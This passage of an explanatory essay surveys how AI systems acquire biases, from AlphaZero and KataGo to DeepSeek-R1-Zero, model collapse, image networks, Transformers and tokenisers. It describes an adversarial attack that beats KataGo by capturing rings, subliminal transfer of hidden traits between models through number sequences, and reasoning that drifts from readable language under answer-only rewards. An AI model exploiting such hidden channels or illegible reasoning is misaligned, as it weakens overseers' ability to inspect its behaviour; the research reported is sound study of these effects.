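In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They recorded the activity of its artificial neurons on positions from human games and tested whether a weighted sum of this activity could predict a concept, such as how safe the king is. Many concepts became much easier to predict as training went on. After 64,000 of the million training steps, the activity accounted for over 75 per cent of the variation in the overall scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to positions. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributes to AlphaZero's evaluation. After about 128,000 steps, these values were close to those beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

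AlphaZero cannot have copied these piece values from people. A queen usually attacks more squares than a knight, so a player who keeps exchanging queens for knights will lose, and anyone who learns to win comes to value the queen more. This fits Minsky's expectation that separate searches find the same useful ideas. But the method can detect only concepts that the researchers thought to test, and the weighted sum may detect something that is merely correlated with the concept.

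AlphaZero's preferences also developed in a different order from human ones. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became common only later. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Measured by entropy, the variety of human first moves grew from the equivalent of 1.3 equally popular moves to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 20 to about 7 or 8. AlphaZero's final figure includes some randomness its designers added to training.

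When two moves are about equally good, the rules don't determine which one a player will prefer. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black can reply with a pawn move or with the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs with different random seeds. Two gave the pawn move a probability of over 85 per cent, and the other two gave the Berlin defence about 90 per cent. Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse, but chess theorists now see little difference. A system can therefore acquire a strong preference by chance if the preference hardly affects its results.

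### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They selected positions in which a weaker and a stronger version of the program chose different moves. They then compared the line of play that the search chose with those it rejected, and treated any pattern of neuron activity that consistently distinguished them as a candidate concept.

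To check that a concept was useful, the researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested it on new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They kept a remaining concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games represented it consistently better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

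Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
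|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying positions that illustrated AlphaZero's concepts, and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but the sample is small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned its general style instead of particular concepts. The researchers did make this comparison with an early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

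AlphaZero gave less weight than people do to the number and value of pieces, and more to space and to how active the pieces were. In one line of play, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting advantage. It also often played on both sides of the board at once, and one grandmaster described such a plan as "not natural". Human players learn rules early on, such as bringing the king to safety, that influence which moves they consider.

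Schut and colleagues suggest that some of these differences come from the players' different goals. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it plays as though its opponent knows as much as it does. A person may complicate a drawn position in the hope that a human opponent will make a mistake. People also simplify winning positions because they tire and have limited time to calculate, whereas AlphaZero's training gave no extra reward for winning quickly. Some human habits that look like biases when the opponent is perfect are therefore sensible when the opponent is another person. Since the grandmasters could learn at least some of AlphaZero's priorities, those priorities seem to differ from human ones more in degree than in kind.

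### Basic errors in Go

In the board game Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, which learns mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. That program's most successful method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. The program could win even when KataGo made ten million evaluations per move. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

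KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacking program won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. Another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which had trained further on the attacks and made 65,536 evaluations per move. Both rates are lower than the original attack's, so the training helped but did not remove the weakness. People find the shapes in these attacks easy to handle.

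Self-play corrects a mistake only if the mistake loses a game. If neither copy of a program ever tries to capture a ring, a wrong evaluation of rings can survive millions of games. Human text likewise barely constrains a language model in very rare situations. But rarity can't fully explain the weakness with rings, which persisted after training that included many ring positions. The right rule may also be hard for the network to learn.

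This error is a better candidate for a difference in kind than AlphaZero's preference for active pieces. Human experts overlook things too, but they don't consistently misjudge a large ring of stones that is about to be captured. Training without human examples allowed a program to surpass human play, but it also left an error that playing against humans would soon have corrected.

### Rewards for correct answers

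DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, relied more on human data than AlphaZero did. It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and then learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions to copy. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it earned one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

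The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

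The method raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model's training on text in many languages, especially English and Chinese.

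The language mixing therefore came from human writing, but R1-Zero didn't have to use a language its readers understood, as human writers usually do. It earned the same reward whether or not anyone could follow its reasoning. Bilingual people also switch languages when they talk to each other, so the mixing is not entirely unlike human behavior.

DeepSeek fixed these problems in a second model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that R1's training began with examples of written reasoning, including some that R1-Zero had produced and human annotators had corrected, and later added a reward for staying in one language. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, encouraging consistent language lowered the model's performance. This suggests that the model's most effective reasoning was somewhat less readable. Longer training could widen the gap between effective and readable reasoning,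 because a reward for the final answer does not favor phrases that only help a reader.

R1-Zero still depended on human text because training could reinforce a correct answer only after the model had produced one. If a base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8 per cent chance of containing a correct one. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a correct answer. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, whereas a random chess player sometimes beats another random player. A model could also write its own problems if a program could check the answers. People would then no longer choose the exercises, but the first attempts would still come from a model of human writing.

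Many human biases also have no effect on the reward. A model's algebra score, for example, does not depend on whether the model prefers a disease programme when its description mentions lives saved. Training on algebra could change that preference indirectly, because the same parameters affect both, but the reward does not favour such a change.

### When models learn from models

Much new text on the internet comes from language models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that such text is hard to distinguish from human writing and often ends up in later models' training data. Developers also train on it deliberately because good human text is scarce.

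Suppose again that people take the sure gain over a gamble in 70 per cent of the scenes in human text. A first model learns this share and writes 100 new scenes, and a second model learns only from those. By chance, 75 of them might contain the sure gain, so the second model would learn a share of 75 per cent. If each model trains only on the previous model's scenes, the share drifts until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent, which takes about 120 generations on average. It then stays there because no examples of the other choice remain. The share has a 70 per cent chance of ending at 100, an extreme version of the human bias, and a 30 per cent chance of ending at 0, a complete reversal of it.

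Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of degeneration model collapse. They also analysed a case in which each generation fits a bell curve to the previous one's output. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the curve's spread shrinks to zero, so all the output ends up at a single point.

When each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, rare behaviour disappears first. If 1 per cent of scenes show an unusual choice, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites research in which this kind of training reduced the representation of minority groups in particular. A chain of models could therefore lose the biases of small populations while keeping those of the majority.

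With a million scenes per generation, random drift would be about 10,000 times slower. But if models write at a temperature below 1, which favours their most probable answers, the share of sure gains changes quickly even with unlimited scenes. The table shows this share in each model's training text when every model writes at a temperature of 0.5. In one column, each model learns only from the previous model's text. In another, people wrote half of its training text. In the last, it learns from equal amounts of text from people and from each earlier model.

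| Model | Only the previous model's text | Half human text | All earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| Third | 97% | 81% | 82% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 82% | 85% |
| Tenth | 100% | 83% | 93% |

Keeping human text in the training data matters a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when generated text replaced the original data, but not when it was added to that data. It also proved, for a simple kind of model, that errors stay below a fixed limit if all the earlier data remain. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites later work that found collapse even with mixed data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. In the table, keeping all earlier text slows the change, but human writing becomes a shrinking share of the total. Keeping the data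 half human stops the collapse, but the bias still settles at 83 per cent instead of 70.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Text from another model can carry a bias even when the text has no visible connection with that bias. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using a prompt that told the teacher it loved cats. They removed every reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, trained the student on the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

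The explanation by Cloud and colleagues depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Suppose that raising one parameter by 1 strengthens a model's preference for cats and also makes it write 347 slightly more often. If training raises this parameter in the teacher, a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers has to raise it too, which strengthens its preference for cats. In a model with different starting parameters, the parameter that controls how often 347 appears might have nothing to do with cats. Real networks spread such links over many parameters.

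Experiments with different models mostly support this explanation. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million sequences of numbers, generated by a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that favoured cats. The student that started as the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another family, OLMo, in either direction.

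But a preference can transfer even when teacher and student don't share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the initial parameters, the order of the training data and other features of small models. A student passed their test if it liked the target animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students passed, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the initial parameters and the order of the data both differed, 19 per cent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. In some models, random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's still transferred much of the preference, so the student could acquire that much just by learning how often the teacher used each number.

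A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred an animal preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities include those for animal names, so the preference is less hidden than in a list of numbers. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers excluded the names from training.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it occurred when they trained only a small add-on to the network, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in its training and in 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so the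 add-on isn't essential.

Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on these answers became better at counting letters. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

Subliminal learning shows that removing biased sentences from training text may not remove the bias. It can also give related models a shared bias that neither people nor other models have. In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers gave the teacher model an ordinary human preference, such as a love of cats. The experiments are evidence that biases can pass between models in hidden ways, but they don't show how strange a bias a teacher could develop on its own.

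### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come from general methods that use a lot of computing power, not from building in human knowledge.

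They argue that human data can't take AI beyond human ability in many important fields, so AI needs a new source of data. They envisage systems that act in the world over long periods, learn from the results, and are rewarded for those results rather than for how people judged their actions in advance. Such systems also wouldn't be limited to reasoning in human terms. If this is right, imitation would no longer keep the systems' biases close to ours.

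AlphaZero is the best evidence for the argument, since it surpassed human players without learning from their games and developed priorities that grandmasters found unfamiliar. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who has won. Proofs have a similar advantage, because a program can check them. Crouse (2025) writes in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* that the work builds on AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics project. A system that learned to treat patients or run a school would have to wait years for some results, and couldn't safely try every option.

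Human choices also enter through the environment and the reward. People invented chess, and they decide whether a hospital's program is rewarded for patients' survival, their comfort or low costs. A reward based on people's approval brings in human judgement more directly. Even a reward that is easy to measure leaves room for arbitrary preferences, as with AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez.

Experience can also produce human-like biases without any human examples. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 with a probability of 0.6 and nothing otherwise, or 6 on average. A learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. In 40 per cent of cases, its first try of the second option gives nothing, and it never chooses that option again, even though it is the better one. The learner then avoids the gamble without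 having read about cautious people or having any fear of losing. Occasionally trying the gamble again would correct this.

The environment can also make caution correct, as it did for the animal that starves if its store of food runs out. A program that repeatedly faced that animal's choice would learn to refuse the gamble if an empty store ended the game and enough food remained to be won later, but to accept it if the game continued after the store ran out. It would need no human examples in either case, and the designer's rules would determine whether it behaved like a cautious person.

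## The architecture of the network

Two networks can train on the same data with the same objective and still acquire different biases, because each structure makes some rules easier to learn than others. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual design for images in the 2010s, passes the same small filter over every part of an image. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine adjustable numbers, however large the image is. In a network without such filters, one artificial neuron connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 black-and-white image needs 50,176. Reusing the filter makes a CNN favor rules that apply across the whole image, even before it sees any data. Once it learns to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere, while the other network has to learn to do so separately for each corner.

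Researchers can test whether a network's architecture causes a bias by training networks with different architectures on the same data toward the same objective. If the bias changes, the architecture had some effect. They can also keep the architecture and change the data or the objective. If the bias then disappears, the architecture did not make it unavoidable. A third method is to test a network before any training. Goldblum and colleagues did this and found that an untrained GPT-2 favoured repetition.

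### Shape and texture

If a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, people call it a cat, but the image networks of the 2010s usually called it an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) measured this difference with 1,280 cue-conflict images, which a program had made by putting the texture of one object on the shape of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), trained on the more than one million labelled photographs in ImageNet, classified the same images. A system's shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

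| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four CNNs differ in shape bias, so architecture probably had some effect. Changing the training images had a larger effect. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which kept the outlines but made the surface patterns useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent.

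Less artificial changes to training also increased shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that standard training shows a network random pieces of each photograph, some as small as 8 per cent of its area. A piece that small may contain plenty of an animal's fur but none of its outline. They used larger pieces, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Changing the architecture or the objective had smaller effects, and none of those changes produced a network that mostly chose by shape.

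By 2023, some models matched people on this test. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested programs that create pictures from descriptions. They added noise to a cue-conflict image, had the program restore it under each possible description, and took the description that gave the closest match as the answer. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent and Stable Diffusion 93 per cent, while individual people ranged from 92 to 99. ViT-22B, a Transformer for images with 22 billion parameters, reached 87 per cent. But these models differ from the older CNNs in structure, size, data and often objective, so the comparison doesn't show which change closed the gap. Chatbots that accept images did less well, with most of those in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) scoring between 53 and 74 per cent.

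A model can have a human-like shape bias without making human-like errors. If a person and a model are each right on 90 per cent of images, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If the real figure is 88 per cent, their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model that Jaini and colleagues tested, but well below the agreement between two people. Earlier, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a Transformer had more shape bias than a ResNet, but the ResNet's full pattern of errors was closer to the human one.

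The test may have exaggerated the original gap. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first point, reporting that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

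Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each system kept. They disrupted shape by cutting an image into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces.

| | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
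| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP (a Transformer that learned from captioned images) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when the shuffling destroyed small shapes, such as a wheel or an ear, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on such shapes and not on texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy it kept, without changing its structure. A ResNet-50 they trained on medical images relied more on colour, and one they trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

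Structure still has some influence. EfficientNet, another CNN with modern training, kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy with 36 pieces. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) changed a CNN so that only the strongest 10 or 20 per cent of its responses counted. This change alone gave the network about as much shape bias as the best image Transformers of the time.

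*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that such conclusions depend heavily on the measure. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. On the original images, networks that leaned toward texture were more accurate when only the training method varied, and less accurate when only the architecture did. With clearer images and a separate score for each cue, networks that leaned toward shape were more accurate in both comparisons. So a texture bias is at most a causal constraint, and engineers can mostly change it without redesigning the network.

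### Patterns that people cannot see

A change to a photograph of a dog can be too small for people to notice and still make a network label it "cat". Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes exploit patterns that people cannot perceive but that do help to predict the label. The paper calls such patterns non-robust features because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

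In one experiment, researchers altered photographs until a network gave each one a new label, then trained a second network on the altered photographs with those labels. To a person, the labels would look wrong, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. The second network still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have added patterns that people can't see but that carry real information about the labels.

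Whether the network or people count as biased depends on the task they are judged on. If the task is to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, a system is right to use every helpful pattern, and people are biased because they ignore some of the evidence. The network is the biased one if the task is to name what a person would see. Ilyas and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the standard of robustness that people choose and the structure of the data. The limits of human eyesight act as an inductive bias, just as the lack of a clock biases a camera towards "green" over "grue". An engineer who wants a network to share the human bias has to build it in or train for it.

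The account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters rather than any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the answers to one labelling task.

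### Places in a text

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models often use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long prompt and worst when it is in the middle. People also recall the first items on a list (the primacy effect) and the last ones (the recency effect) best.

In each layer of a Transformer, attention computes a weighted average of information from several tokens for every token. Most language models have a causal mask, which limits each token's average to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens and every average is equally weighted. After one layer, the third token contains equal shares of information from all three. Half of the second token's information now comes from the first, so in the next layer the first token's information reaches the third both directly and through the second. The first token's share of the third rises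 to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 per cent.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of influence approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The proof assumes that the parameters stay within certain limits. Most models also have a position encoding, which marks each token's position. Common versions weaken attention to distant tokens, which favours recent ones. Adding layers shifts the balance toward the beginning of the text, while weakening attention more strongly with distance shifts it toward the end.

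Real Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to the information a token already carries. The table shows where the third token's information comes from if the old information and the new average count equally. This example doesn't use position encoding.

| Layers | First, second and third token, attention only | First, second and third token, with residual connections |
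|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share after two or three layers, even though the example doesn't take the tokens' meanings into account. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) developed a detailed version of this calculation in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, in which the weight of the residual connection varies between layers. Across 30 combinations of model and text, the average gap between the predicted and measured influence of each token was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone.

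In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found that the start and end of the input influence the output more than the middle does, even in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2. This U-shaped pattern appeared with or without the usual position encoding, and standard training did not remove it. This is strong evidence that the network's structure is one cause of position bias. However, an untrained network cannot answer questions, so the result shows only how much each position affects the output, not how accurately a model uses the information there.

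Training data can also produce the U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find an item in a sequence. When the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions but did not show the curve. It appeared when the relevant item always came first or last. A 2025 paper whose title also begins *Lost in the Middle* reports that models developed the curve when they learned a task that needed long-term memory together with one that needed short-term memory. Ordinary text may create similar demands, for example because a document's opening often states its subject. The network's structure and its training data could therefore reinforce each other.

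The resemblance to people is partial. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) gave models of different sizes lists of 20 facts, and found a primacy effect in all of them but a recency effect in only some. The causes also seem different. Psychologists often explain primacy by saying that people rehearse the first items more, and recency by saying that the last few items are still in short-term memory. A Transformer has the whole list available when it answers. A person who could read the list from a sheet of paper would show little of either effect.

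Engineers can also remove the model's bias with a method that nobody can apply to a brain. According to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), only the causal mask and the position encoding make a Transformer's output depend on the order of the documents in its prompt. If both treat the documents alike, their order no longer affects the output.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

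Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, which is based on common sequences of characters, not on syllables or meaning. It might cut "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the network receives three codes instead of ten letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) had GPT-4o count the letter "r" in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate, which it attributes to these codes. A person who has to count the "r"s in a spoken word is in a similar position, because the sound doesn't show the spelling.

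Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model could learn a table of how many each token contains (none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry") and add them up. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this method always gives the right total, provided the tokens join up to form the word. The table is finite because the list of tokens is finite. The tokeniser therefore makes some things harder to learn but does not rule them out in principle.

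Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty tokens explain. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors depended strongly on how often the letter occurred and less on how the tokeniser split the word, which suggests that counting itself is difficult for the models. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), models could count letters meaningfully only when the researchers separated the letters in the strings. Even then, the models counted rare letters 6 to 12 per cent better than common ones. A person counting letters on paper would have little reason to find "b" easier than "a".

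The effect of tokens is clearer with numbers. If a tokeniser cuts digits into groups of three from the left, the token "123" stands for 1,230 in 1234, for 12,300 in 12345 and for 123,000 in 123456. The groups match the ones that people mark with commas only when the number of digits is divisible by three. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, made fewer errors in lining up the columns of a sum at exactly these lengths. Models that receive each digit separately did not show this pattern.

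An error rate that falls at every third length is hard to match with any human bias, though someone who wrote numbers in badly placed groups might make similar mistakes. Separate digits are not clearly better, because the models that used them tended to misalign columns more often overall.

### Languages that people could not learn

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people have an inborn bias toward languages of a certain form, and that language models must lack it, since they learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. Linguists call a language impossible if its rules are unlike those of any human language, for example if a word's place depends on counting positions.

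In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2's structure favours human-like languages. They changed English in several ways, from randomly shuffling the words to adding rules based on counting, and trained small versions of GPT-2 on each result. The models learned the altered languages less well than English, which suggested that the structure does favour human-like languages.

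A language can be hard to learn for reasons unrelated to human preferences. Randomly shuffling a five-word sentence gives 120 possible orders. If only one of them makes sense in English, shuffling adds ln 120, or about 4.8, to the average penalty for the sentence, and no learner can avoid this. If every sentence is reversed instead, a reader can always turn it back, so a perfect predictor would have the same total penalty on reversed English as on English. Only a comparison between languages that a perfect predictor would find equally hard can reveal the learner's own preferences.

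*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection. It reviews earlier experiments and concludes that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the impossible languages they struggle with are random or more complex. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested new alterations in many languages and found that GPT-2 did not separate possible languages from impossible ones. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 learned languages with heavily altered structure as long as the meaning remained recoverable, although some of these languages were harder than others. The researchers considered only the completely random shuffle impossible to learn.

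The later evidence therefore favours Chomsky's claim about the models, at least for the alterations researchers have tried. It does not establish his claim about people, since nobody can raise children in an impossible language to check. If the models lack the bias, their fluency in human grammar comes mainly from their training text. In that case, a Transformer trained on the writings of a very different species could become just as fluent in a language that no child could learn.

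### Giving a network a chosen prior

A network's architecture determines only part of its inductive bias, because the starting values of its parameters also affect what it learns easily. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used metalearning to choose those values. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes the method, in which researchers write down a prior for the possible languages or concepts, draw many of them at random from that prior, and use them as the network's training tasks.

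The resulting network learned simple artificial languages from few examples, as a Bayesian learner with that prior does. It also learned from ordinary English text, where it handled recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same kind) better than a standard network. The prior could equally well have favoured languages unlike any human one. If the method works, engineers can move a network's inductive bias toward or away from the human one without changing the network's structure.

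Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, doubt that distilling Bayesian priors into a network works. They argue that the method gives the network favourable starting values but no prior in the standard sense, since the objective stays the same and never penalises unlikely languages. Favourable starting values still count as a prior in the broad sense of an inductive bias. More damagingly, they find that the network overfits, following its examples too closely, and generalises poorly to data it has not seen, unlike a real Bayesian learner. A network can therefore imitate a prior on some tests without having fully acquired it.

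### Do capable networks become alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that architecture matters less as networks improve. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, capable models converge on the same representation of the world, even if they differ in structure, objective or type of data. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

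Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so the main test compares which items each network encodes as similar. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, researchers take each photograph and find the ten others that an image network encodes most similarly. They then take the photograph's caption and find the ten other captions that a language model encodes most similarly. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 40 per cent. Unrelated encodings would give about 1 per cent. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models converge to.

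Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size alone can inflate such scores. For example, a researcher may compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each offer 1,600, so the best match tends to be higher for the larger networks even if all the scores are noise. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured how much similarity remained after shuffling the pairs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared, while the growth in shared neighbours remained.

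Two networks can give each item the same nearest neighbour but place the items at very different distances. If one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third item is an outlier only in the second.

The correction is open to question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, agree that shared neighbours are weak evidence for a common representation. They also show that correcting the best match over many layers can remove a trend in overall similarity, so they regard convergence in overall similarity as undecided. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because models could also agree on accidental correlations in their data.

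Even complete convergence of their representations would not give networks the same biases. Two agents can represent a bet identically and still choose differently if one minds losses more. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues extracted more information about shape from the later layers of an image-classifying CNN than its classifications reflected. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, the network represented the cat's shape but classified the image as an elephant because of the skin.

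Networks can also become more like each other without becoming more like people. All four CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested preferred texture, but people did not. Jaini and colleagues found that models trained to choose labels tended to get the same images wrong, while models that generate pictures made errors closer to human ones.

When networks agree with people, the data could be the reason. Most models in these comparisons learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, which reflect what people thought was worth recording. A better test of whether the world itself causes the agreement would use networks trained on data no person had selected, such as recordings from a robot that moves at random.

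## Training to predict text

A language model can acquire biases that the writers of its training text did not have, because training corrects its mistakes in predicting the next token. The writers mostly had other aims, such as informing someone or getting a sum right. When a user asks the model to follow an exact rule, habits that help it predict text can lead to errors that the writers would be unlikely to make.

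### Working out errors from the training task

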